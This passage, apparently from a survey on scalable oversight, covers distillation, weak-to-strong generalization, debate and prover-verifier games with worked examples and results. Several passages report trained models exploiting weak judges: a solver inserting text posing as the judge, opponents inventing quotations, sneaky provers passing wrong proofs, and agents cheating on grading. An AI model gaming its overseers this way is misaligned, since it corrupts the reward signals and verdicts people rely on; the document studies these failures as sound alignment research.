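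In a made-up example, a teacher has a loss of 3.0 and the student falls short of it by 0.1, so the student's loss is 3.1. A better teacher, with a loss of 2.6, might leave a shortfall of 0.2, giving a student loss of 2.8. An even better teacher, with a loss of 2.3, might leave a shortfall of 0.6, which would raise the student's loss to 2.9.

The formula switches between two regimes at a certain ratio of $L_T$ to $\tilde L_S$, so the gap that matters is between the teacher and what the student could learn alone, which depends on the student's training data as well as its size. Zhang and colleagues' linear rule is the special case where every teacher has the most efficient mix of size and data, because size then determines loss. The shortfall in the formula is always positive, so it predicts that a student never beats its teacher, but some students in the experiments did.

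Compute also affects the choice of teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training on real text always catches up with distillation, given enough data or compute. If a developer has to train a teacher for only one student, ordinary training is better at any compute budget. When they counted the compute for both training and running the teacher, the best teacher size grew with the budget until it was slightly larger than the student, then levelled off, because a large teacher takes a lot of compute to run on every token.

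### Why a student fails to fit a strong teacher

Busbridge and colleagues found in all their experiments that the KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher improved. They attribute this to limits on which functions the student can represent and how well training finds them. They reproduced the effect in kernel regression and in small networks on synthetic data, so it isn't specific to language.

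Guo and colleagues point to the teacher's confidence as a more specific obstacle. A large classifier that already gets every training example right can still lower its training loss by raising the probability of the right class closer to 1. It does this by enlarging its *logits*, the raw scores behind the probabilities. A small student may learn the same pattern of logits without making them as large.

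Suppose the teacher's logits for three classes are 10, 6 and 0, and the student's are 5, 3 and 0. The student's logits are half the teacher's, so both rank the classes in the same order. But the teacher gives the top class 98% and the student gives it 88%, so the distillation loss still pushes the student to become more certain. Rescaling both logit vectors to the same length removes the difference.

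In one comparison, rescaling beat ordinary distillation by 0.8 to 2.2 points for all five pairs of networks. Training students to match only the length of the teacher's logits left four of the five slightly worse than students trained without a teacher. So, at least in image classifiers, part of the capacity gap comes from what the student is trained to copy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gap may matter less when a student is trained only on the teacher's text, as with proprietary models, because the text does not include the teacher's probabilities.

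### Labels from a weaker teacher

The classic experiment on weaker teachers is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which OpenAI researchers used small models as stand-ins for people who supervise models more capable than themselves. For each task, they followed three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a weak model on correct labels and had it label new examples.
2. They fine-tuned a strong pretrained model on those weak labels.
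3. They fine-tuned another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares the three results:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that matches the ceiling scores 1. EleutherAI, an open research group, notes that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, including its flaws, scores 0. The measure becomes unstable when the teacher and ceiling are close. If they were at 78% and 80%, an error of one percentage point in measuring the student would change the PGR by 0.5.

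The pretrained models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. Students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing, but the size of the gain depended on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student with the same teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language classification tasks | Over 20% even at the widest gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
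| Chess puzzles (predicting the best move) | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, over 40% at some small gaps | Falls |
| Reward modelling on ChatGPT preference data | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Does not fall |

Widening the gap with a larger student helped on language tasks but hurt in chess, so the compute gap alone doesn't predict the outcome. The reward-modelling result is the most discouraging for oversight, because developers use reward models to train other models. That experiment measured only how accurately the students predicted preferences, and did not use the students to train a policy.

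### Letting the student disagree

A student with unlimited data and training time would learn to predict its teacher's labels exactly, including the mistakes. The students in the experiment partly did this. When the gap between teacher and student was wide, the student's accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires the correct labels.

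Larger students nevertheless copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. Both findings can be true because a larger student starts out knowing the task better, so its performance can fall further as it learns the teacher's errors.

The *auxiliary confidence loss* adds a term to the plain loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. In effect, the student trains on a blend of the teacher's label and its own prediction. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.2. If the student's prediction is rounded up to 1 and the two have equal weight, the target is 0.6. The student becomes less sure but still answers "yes", whereas the plain loss would pull it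 towards 0.2.

For the smallest teacher and the largest student, the extra term raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 trained this way by a GPT-2-level teacher typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. When the gap between teacher and student was small, the extra term did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, presumably because the student had less knowledge of its own.

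The set-up may also make the problem too easy. The students' pretraining text came from people, who are stronger than the weak teachers, so the students had already seen good performance on these tasks. A model that surpasses people would have no examples from anyone stronger than its human teachers. It may also have learned to predict human judgements very well, which would make human errors easier to copy than a small model's errors were.

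### Weak-to-strong training in 2026

Plain versions of these methods still recover little of the gap on harder data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter one on chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of nine Claude agents then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

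The agents' methods relied heavily on information already in the student. One method, which reached a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong and combined the label with the student's own preference. Another, which reached 0.93, searched the student's internal activations for a direction that separates better answers from worse ones. It used the teacher's labels to determine which end of that direction meant "better" and how much to trust each example.

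The score of 0.97 may be somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions for grading as often as they liked, and some cheated, for example by trying random seeds and keeping the best. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but a second failed on coding, where the student's initial predictions were weaker. Wen and colleagues then took the method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the untrained model's preferences being too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that better prompting would have brought those preferences out.

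### When a student sheds its teacher's errors

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) linked the student's gain to its *misfit*, the amount by which it still disagrees with its teacher after training. For example, suppose every possible predictor is a point on a plane, with the truth at the origin, and the student can reach only points on the horizontal axis. A teacher at (3, 4) has a squared error of 3² + 4² = 25. The closest the student can get to the teacher is (3, 0), which has a squared error of 9. The misfit is 4² = 16, which equals the student's improvement of 25 − 9.

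The student cannot represent the vertical part of the error, so it drops that part and keeps the horizontal part. A teacher at (5, 0) also has an error of 25, but the student can copy it exactly, so the misfit is zero and the student does no better than the teacher. Even a strong student can be restricted in this way, because fine-tuning on limited data changes a pretrained model mostly in ways that its existing features make easy, and those changes may not include copying a small model's mistakes.

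The early theory assumed that the student's possible predictors form a convex set, which usually fails for classifiers. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed that assumption and proved that, on average over training runs,

$$\text{student error} \le \text{teacher error} - (\text{misfit} - \epsilon).$$

The residual ε depends on a hypothetical average teacher. Many teachers, such as ones trained on different samples of data, could have led to the same student, and the average teacher's prediction is the mean of their predictions. For squared error, ε is twice the student's root-mean-square error times the student's root-mean-square distance from the average teacher.

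Suppose the teacher's squared error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08. If the student's root-mean-square error is 0.35 and its distance from the average teacher is 0.05, then ε is 0.035 and the inequality limits the student's squared error to at most 0.155. The student's actual squared error is 0.35², or about 0.12. If the distance were 0.15, ε would be 0.105, which is more than the misfit, so the inequality would no longer guarantee that the student improves on the teacher.

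Misfit therefore helps only when it comes from averaging out the random errors of one teacher's training. A student that disagrees with its teacher at random has a large misfit but also a large ε. If the student copies its teacher, both are small, and it ends up with the teacher's error. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the possible teachers share, so a weak teacher passes its systematic errors on to the student.

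Xu and colleagues proved for a ridge regression example that ε approaches zero as the student gets larger while the misfit stays positive, which gives one reason why larger students do better. Their analysis of classification also suggests that students do better when they make confident predictions, which is consistent with the success of the confidence loss. The inequality is more useful for explaining gains than for predicting them, because computing ε requires the student's true error and an average over teachers that nobody has trained.

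### How long to train, and on how many labels

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns against training a strong student too long on weak labels. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) later showed in theory how much can depend on stopping in time. They studied two-layer networks in which only the last layer learns and a wider network counts as stronger. The student is infinitely wide and has unlimited data from the teacher. Gradient descent learns the broad patterns in the data first. If the true function is one of those patterns, the student learns it before most of the teacher's errors, which lie largely in finer patterns.

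With the best stopping time, the student's error shrinks in proportion to the square of the teacher's, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. No stopping time can improve on the square. Ignoring constants, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of around 0.01. If training never stops, the student reproduces the teacher and gains nothing. When the true function mixes broad and fine patterns, a single stopping time may not suit them all, and the gain can be smaller.

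Limiting the number of labels can have the same effect as stopping early. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026), a teacher and a student use the same kind of linear regression in the same number of dimensions, and both train to convergence. The student trains on only *m* *pseudo-labels*, the teacher's predictions on new inputs. Its solution has to lie in an *m*-dimensional subspace, so it cannot copy the teacher completely. With too few pseudo-labels it misses the signal, and with too many it inherits the teacher's noise. In between, it outperforms the teacher, even though the two are otherwise equally strong. Depending on the data and the noise, the student can also outperform the teacher with any number of pseudo-labels below the number of dimensions, or only within two separate ranges.

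When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than the teacher, the amount of the teacher's error that the student inherited depended on whether labels or features were scarcer. When labels were scarcer, adding too many removed the student's advantage over the teacher, but when features were scarcer, extra labels did no harm and even helped. They see the same pattern in Busbridge and colleagues' language models, where students trained on enough teacher-labelled text eventually stopped outperforming weaker teachers. Those experiments did not test the mechanism, so they show only that the results follow a similar pattern.

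### Choosing among weak teachers

Choosing the most accurate of several weak models as the teacher can produce a worse student. In the picture of the plane, a teacher at (3, 0) has a squared error of 9 and a teacher at (1, 5) has a squared error of 26, but the student inherits an error of 9 from the first and 1 from the second.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) develops this point for squared error and students that learn linearly. In one of its examples, the weak teachers' average squared error is 5 in both of two cases. The student's error is 3 when the teachers' largest errors lie outside what the student can represent, and 6 when they don't. The student can do worse than its teachers, as in the second case, because it also has error from the parts of the truth it cannot represent.

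No amount of unlabelled data can determine which teacher to use. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same teacher predictions and the same resulting students but different correct answers. A student that learns from the first teacher has an error 3 lower than that teacher's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. A small number of correct labels is enough to choose between teachers. The number needed depends on how many directions of disagreement between the candidate students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. The number of such directions is at most one less than the number of teachers.

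These results don't carry over exactly to fine-tuning a whole language model, which isn't linear. But they suggest training a student on each teacher's labels and comparing the students, rather than the teachers, on only a few trusted examples. Li and Cai cite Goel and colleagues' finding that gains depend on how the teacher's knowledge complements the student's, which also supports comparing the students.

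### Copying answers and maximising scores

A weak overseer's mistakes have different effects on a student that copies the overseer and a policy that maximises its scores. A mistake affects the student in proportion to how often the overseer makes it, but affects the policy in proportion to how much reward the mistake earns, even if it is extremely rare at first.

Suppose an overseer answers 90% of questions correctly. A student that copies it perfectly is also right 90% of the time. If the overseer instead judges a policy's answers, it might score one rare kind of wrong answer above right ones, and the policy could then learn to give that kind of answer almost every time, as in the earlier worked example of over-optimisation. Too much training can therefore take a policy far below its judge's level, whereas it brings a student back to roughly its teacher's level.

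Copying also limits how much a student can gain. By contrast, the policy that Kenton and colleagues trained with plain grading solved more problems at its peak than its judge could, because the judge's verdicts selected among answers the policy had written. Similarly, weak prover policies can help a stronger learner because it uses their success rates to compare steps and doesn't have to imitate them.

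*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) combines a weak teacher with an accurate reward. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. This can at best reproduce the teacher's policy, so a weak teacher limits the student. Adding a reward only produces a compromise between matching the teacher and earning reward.

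Park and colleagues instead let a programmatic check of the final answer set the direction of training, and use the teacher only to adjust the size of the steps. They compare the teacher with the same model before its reinforcement learning, which gives a direction *d* in which the teacher's preferences changed. If *g* is the student's own policy gradient for a token, the new gradient is

$$\tilde g = g + \lambda\,(d^\top g)\,d,$$

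where *d* has length 1 and λ is at least 0. With λ = 1, *d* = (1, 0) and *g* = (3, 4), the result is (6, 4). The student moves faster where the check and the teacher agree. If *g* were (−3, 4), the result would be (−6, 4), so the student would also move away from the teacher faster where the check favours it. The new gradient is zero only where the old one is, so the teacher does not add a goal of its own.

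This method brought an 8-billion-parameter student to the level of its 4-billion-parameter teacher in 33% to 67% fewer updates than GRPO. The student then kept improving, while on-policy distillation levelled off. An 8-billion-parameter student that learned from four specialised 4-billion-parameter teachers eventually outperformed all four. The savings are in updates, not compute, and each update also requires running the teacher and its earlier version on the student's answers. The method also needs an accurate check, because it amplifies whatever is rewarded, including anything rewarded by mistake.

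How a learner responds to weak rewards also depends on what it could do beforehand. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with little data, noisy rewards or proxy rewards. In the models that generalised, training reward and performance on other problems rose together for a long time, while in the others the reward quickly reached its maximum because the models had memorised. The best predictor of success was whether a model's reasoning steps already supported its final answers before training. Llama-3.2-3B failed in all three settings until the researchers trained it on more text from the subject and on written-out reasoning, so some imitation prepared it to learn from weak rewards.

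### Weak models that write critiques

A weak model can also point out possible problems in a stronger model's answer without giving a label or verdict. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that this requires less of the weak model. The weak model may only need to say that a condition is missing or that a boundary case needs checking, as long as the comment doesn't mislead.

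They first tested the idea without training. The strong model answered, the weak model wrote a critique, and the strong model revised its answer. Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) received critiques from a 3.8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-8B received them from Qwen3-1.7B. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Test | Strong model alone (1 / 16 attempts) | With weak critiques (1 / 16 attempts) |
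| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions), Phi-4 | 50.5 / 83.8 | 52.0 / 90.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions), Phi-4 | 61.6 / 77.8 | 72.1 / 90.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (mathematics), Qwen3-8B | 71.7 / 86.7 | 75.0 / 90.0 |

The weak model solved only 40.0% of the mathematics problems in one attempt, yet the strong model scored higher with its critiques than without them. Some of the gain may come from the second try, because the strong model wrote two answers per attempt with critiques and one without, and the researchers did not test revision without a critique. They also tested critiques selected for having turned a right answer into a wrong one. With those, the 16-attempt score on IFEval was still 88.0%, so most of the gain there did not depend on good critiques. On GPQA, the score fell to 83.3%, slightly below the strong model's score without critiques, which is better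 evidence that the content of a critique matters.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to do without the critiques. In each round, the strong model writes several answers to each question, the weak model criticises them, and the strong model revises them. They keep a critique only if it is relevant and useful and the revised answer is correct. The teacher is the strong model with the critique in its prompt, and the student is the same model without the critique. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on the original answer. Because the weak model never supplies these probabilities, the student is not trained to match the weak model's ability.

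On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still close to that level at the end of training. The results of the reasoning experiment were much noisier. Qwen3-1.7B-Base criticised the stronger Qwen3-4B-Base's answers to 129 science questions during training. The researchers tested the stronger model, without critiques, on 121 other questions, where its average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but finished at 39.3%. The filter used the correct answers to decide which critiques to keep, so the weak model was not the only source of supervision. On tasks where nobody can check the revised answer, developers would need another way to tell helpful critiques from misleading ones.

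## Debate and prover-verifier games with a weaker judge

In the critique experiments, a weak model commented on a stronger one's answers. In debate and prover-verifier games, the strong model instead helps a weaker one judge the strong model's answers. In debate, a second copy of the strong model looks for mistakes. In a prover-verifier game, the strong model learns to write solutions that a weak model can check.

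Both approaches rely on the judge often being able to confirm a mistake it could not have found. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge can examine only two steps carefully. If it picks them at random, it catches the mistake 10% of the time. If the strong model points to the step with the mistake, the judge only has to examine that one. This works only if the judge can follow the step and the strong model has an incentive to point to a real mistake.

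### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One player defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each player has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that models trained this way will find it easier to win with true answers than with false ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the intended play, in which the players keep narrowing the dispute to specific flaws in each other's arguments until a person can settle what is left.

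A dishonest player can block this process with an argument that is easy to produce but hard to refute. The opponent may know that a long argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Prover-estimator debate* is a protocol designed to avoid it, in which one player breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained agents to play such games, and the agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information.

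Early experiments with language models mostly tested whether reading a debate helps a judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that only the debaters could read, and the debates helped weaker judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate helps less when the judge can also read the story, so some of the benefit probably came from the debaters passing on evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. When the judge was weaker than the debaters, but not too weak, debate gave it little or no advantage over answering alone.

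*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that training models to debate made a judge more accurate. Its debaters had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether debate teaches a model to give better answers, which is what matters when the judge acts as an overseer.

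### Training a solver against an opponent

Kenton and colleagues tested that in 2026 with the Gemini models described earlier, on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A single policy plays both solver and opponent, with a different prompt for each role. The solver writes a solution, the opponent writes a critique, and the frozen Flash Lite judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. The solver's and opponent's rewards always sum to 1, so the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game.

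After training, developers would use only the solver's first answer, as Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work. The opponent serves only to make the reward more accurate, so it may argue against right answers too.

To train both roles, the algorithm picks one turn of the debate at random, keeps the earlier turns fixed and samples several versions of that turn. Each version leads to its own verdict. The policy learns from these verdicts which solutions to a problem and which critiques of a given solution convince the judge.

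The researchers compared debate with two single-player runs. In one, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the other, the reward came from reference answers, which gives an approximate ceiling.

| Source of the reward | Peak validation accuracy | After the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
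| Reference answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the reference answers. That is a gain of only 2.1 points, measured over three runs without an opponent and four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

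The stability after the peak is more useful than the 2.1 points, because developers without reference answers are likely to train past the peak.

To track the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which equals

$$(t-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{a\,(1-a)}},$$

where *t* and *f* are the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, *p* is the share of the policy's answers that are right, and *a* is the share of all its answers that the judge accepts. Suppose a policy gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. A judge that accepts 63 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.61. If the policy learns to write wrong answers so convincing that the judge accepts 27 of the 30, the coefficient drops to 0, because the judge now accepts 90% of both kinds.

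Without an opponent, the coefficient fell steadily during training. The solver learned to insert comments that posed as the judge or as a debate opponent, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With an opponent, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. The solver did not learn the same tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

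Simpler changes to the judge's task did not help. When the judge chose between two solutions, the policy learned to exploit it faster than in the baseline. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

### A weakened judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They compared three formats: the solution alone, the solution with a critique, and the solution with a critique and the solver's rebuttal.

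The policy exploited the weakened judge fastest when there was no opponent. Adding a critique slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the policy was nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a critique. The weakened judge was less reliable at the start, but its reliability then declined at a similar rate. The researchers suggest that this rate may matter more than initial reliability for keeping accuracy high, although a less reliable judge also slows learning.

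In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal made no difference because a critique alone kept the judge reliable. An extra turn may therefore make up for some of a judge's weakness but not improve a judge that is already reliable.

The debates themselves were less encouraging. With the weakened judge, the opponent made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. In its rebuttal, the solver used capital letters and made accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal.

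### Opponents that exploit the judge

An opponent can hack the judge just as a solver can. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a word limit, the opponent's critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The solver's accuracy collapsed. They prevented this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising the opponent for exceeding the limit. The limits may also stop the opponent from explaining a subtle error properly.

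Prompting the opponent to be honest had no lasting effect. When prompted to confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training. By the end, it rarely conceded under any prompt, because conceding earned it less reward.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the opponent would do better if rewarded for accuracy. They froze the solver and trained only the opponent, using reference answers. The opponent learned to label solutions reasonably accurately when rewarded for doing so, but it improved slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. A strong opponent may therefore correctly identify a wrong answer and still fail to convince a weak judge.

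Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which hacking got worse during training. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver's accuracy rose, but the opponent learned to win with spurious critiques. The starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of the problems, and the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. When few answers are wrong, an opponent has to attack correct ones to win often, which may have encouraged the spurious critiques.

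A solver can improve even as the judge becomes less accurate, because the solver's updates depend on differences between the scores its answers receive. Suppose 80% of a solver's answers are right. Without an opponent, the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so 80% of its verdicts are correct. With an aggressive opponent, it accepts 50% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so only 58% are correct. But the gap between the two acceptance rates grows from 30 to 40 percentage points, so the expected signal in favour of right answers is stronger. If the opponent becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, the signal disappears.

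Researchers disagree about whether the opponent has to train alongside the solver. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a frozen opponent did no better than no opponent, and they conclude that training both is essential. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found little benefit from a stronger opponent in a 2026 experiment that used best-of-*N* selection as a stand-in for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker open model judged the results. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Accuracy no longer fell when the judge was shown an ordinary critique, and selecting the most damaging critiques instead made no measurable difference.

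That experiment's main analysis covered only 28 problems, and selection works on each problem separately. Reinforcement learning can find a trick that works on many problems, and a frozen opponent cannot adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that such tricks generalize easily. When they cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the policy's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did.

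### When a critique improves the judge's verdict

Elasky and colleagues studied five pairs of models, without training them, to see when a critique helps a weaker judge. A strong model answers a question, and a second copy of it, the reviewer, may agree or disagree with the answer. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears only the first model's defence of its answer. They scored the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. The tasks were programming problems from CodeContests+ and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

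| Strong model and judge | Tasks | Solved by the strong model / judge | Gap in solving | Change in macro-F1 with a reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | 8.5 points | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | 8.7 points | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | 13.2 points | −0.2 |
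| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | 31.7 points | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | 50.0 points | +14.0 |

The gap in judging is a better guide to the benefit than the gap in solving accuracy, which does not predict it. In the three pairs that gained from the reviewer, the reviewer was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the reviewer was about as good as the judge, so it had little to add. The first two pairs have almost the same gap in solving accuracy, but only one of them gained.

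The judges also used the critiques differently. Elasky and colleagues measured how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had independently checked the answer. In the pairs that gained, this rate was at least 78% in every format. For gpt-oss-20B, it fell from 67–82% without a reviewer to 16–31% with one, because the judge summarised the critique instead of testing it. Qwen3-4B showed a smaller drop. Both problems appeared in the same two pairs, so we can't tell from the experiment which one prevented the gain.

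Where the reviewer helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers. The false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many right answers as before. In training, reducing false positives is more valuable than reducing false negatives, because false positives are the errors a policy can exploit.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post on the same research, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe the condition as a minimum level of judge capability. The results on code fit that description, since the judge that benefited solved more problems than the two that did not. But Gemini 3 Flash benefited on puzzles even though it could solve only 12.5% of them, so the minimum is not the same solving accuracy on every task.

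Later turns added almost nothing. In the pairs that gained, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. This seems to conflict with the weakened-judge experiment, where the rebuttal helped. The reason may be that the opponent in that experiment had learned to bluff through reinforcement learning, which gave the solver false claims to answer. The reviewers in this experiment had no such training.

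*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit for model judges when each debater had to defend an assigned position, so that one always argued for a falsehood. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve when they heard a single adviser. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic.

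Of the weaker models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below chance. People had more room to improve than most of the models, so the researchers also ran versions that instructed half of the model judges to hold a false belief. These judges started near 50%, and only two of the five commercial models then improved significantly, by 7 and 10 points. A debate can therefore mislead a judge that is much weaker than the debaters, and the protocol does not guarantee that the truthful side will be more convincing.

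### Prover-verifier games

Prover-verifier games are meant to make the solution itself easier to judge. One model, the *prover*, writes the solution, and a weaker model, the *verifier*, scores it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces the idea to interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, where a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions the prover before deciding whether to accept the claim. That theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly, which a neural network is not guaranteed to do.

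In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) require two properties. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if solution $z$ to problem $x$ has the right answer and 0 otherwise, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score from 0 to 1.

- **Completeness:** the prover $\pi$ always writes right solutions that the verifier accepts, so $c(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$ for every problem.
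- **Soundness:** no prover $\pi'$ of the same kind can get a wrong solution past the verifier, so $c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$ implies $v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$.

A verifier that rejects everything is sound but not complete, and one that accepts everything is not sound. Real models can meet these conditions only approximately. In the experiments, completeness means the prover is usually right and the verifier usually accepts its correct solutions. Soundness means the verifier rarely accepts wrong solutions from attackers with limited training.

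The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A single prover plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In the *helpful* role it earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the *sneaky* role for wrong ones that do. Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using a balanced mixture of solutions from the original prover and from earlier rounds.
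2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning to convince this verifier in both roles.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models restart from their original weights.

The algorithm subtracts the average verifier score in each group of solutions from each solution's score. Any solution at or below the average gets a reward of −1. For a solution above the average, the reward is the difference, which is positive if the solution suits the prover's role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and negative if it does not. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, for an average of 0.5, and the first solution is wrong while the second is right. In the helpful role, the rewards are −1.5, +0.5, −1 and −1. In the sneaky role, they are +1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1.

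This rule sometimes penalises a helpful prover for a correct but unconvincing solution. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. Under that reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, so a verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Under the original rule, a very small model could separate the two styles almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but did no better than chance in the last.

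The paper proves that an ideal version of the game produces exactly the two properties it requires. The proof assumes that the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover makes its best reply, and that the prover can represent any mapping from problems to solutions. Neural networks satisfy neither assumption exactly, so the evidence that the method works has to come from the experiments.

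### How much smaller the verifier can be

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size and measured it by pretraining compute relative to the prover's.

| Verifier's compute ÷ prover's | Result of training |
| --- | --- |
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | The sneaky prover took longer to fool the verifier in later rounds |
| 1 | Accurate provers, but poor legibility and a verifier that became no more robust |

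This is one of the few experiments in which an overseer may have done badly because it was too close to the learner. The researchers suggest that a prover can more easily predict, and so exploit, the mistakes of a verifier like itself. The smallest verifier may have failed because it couldn't check the solutions. They caution that poor settings could also explain both failures, because they tuned the mixture of training data only for a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute.

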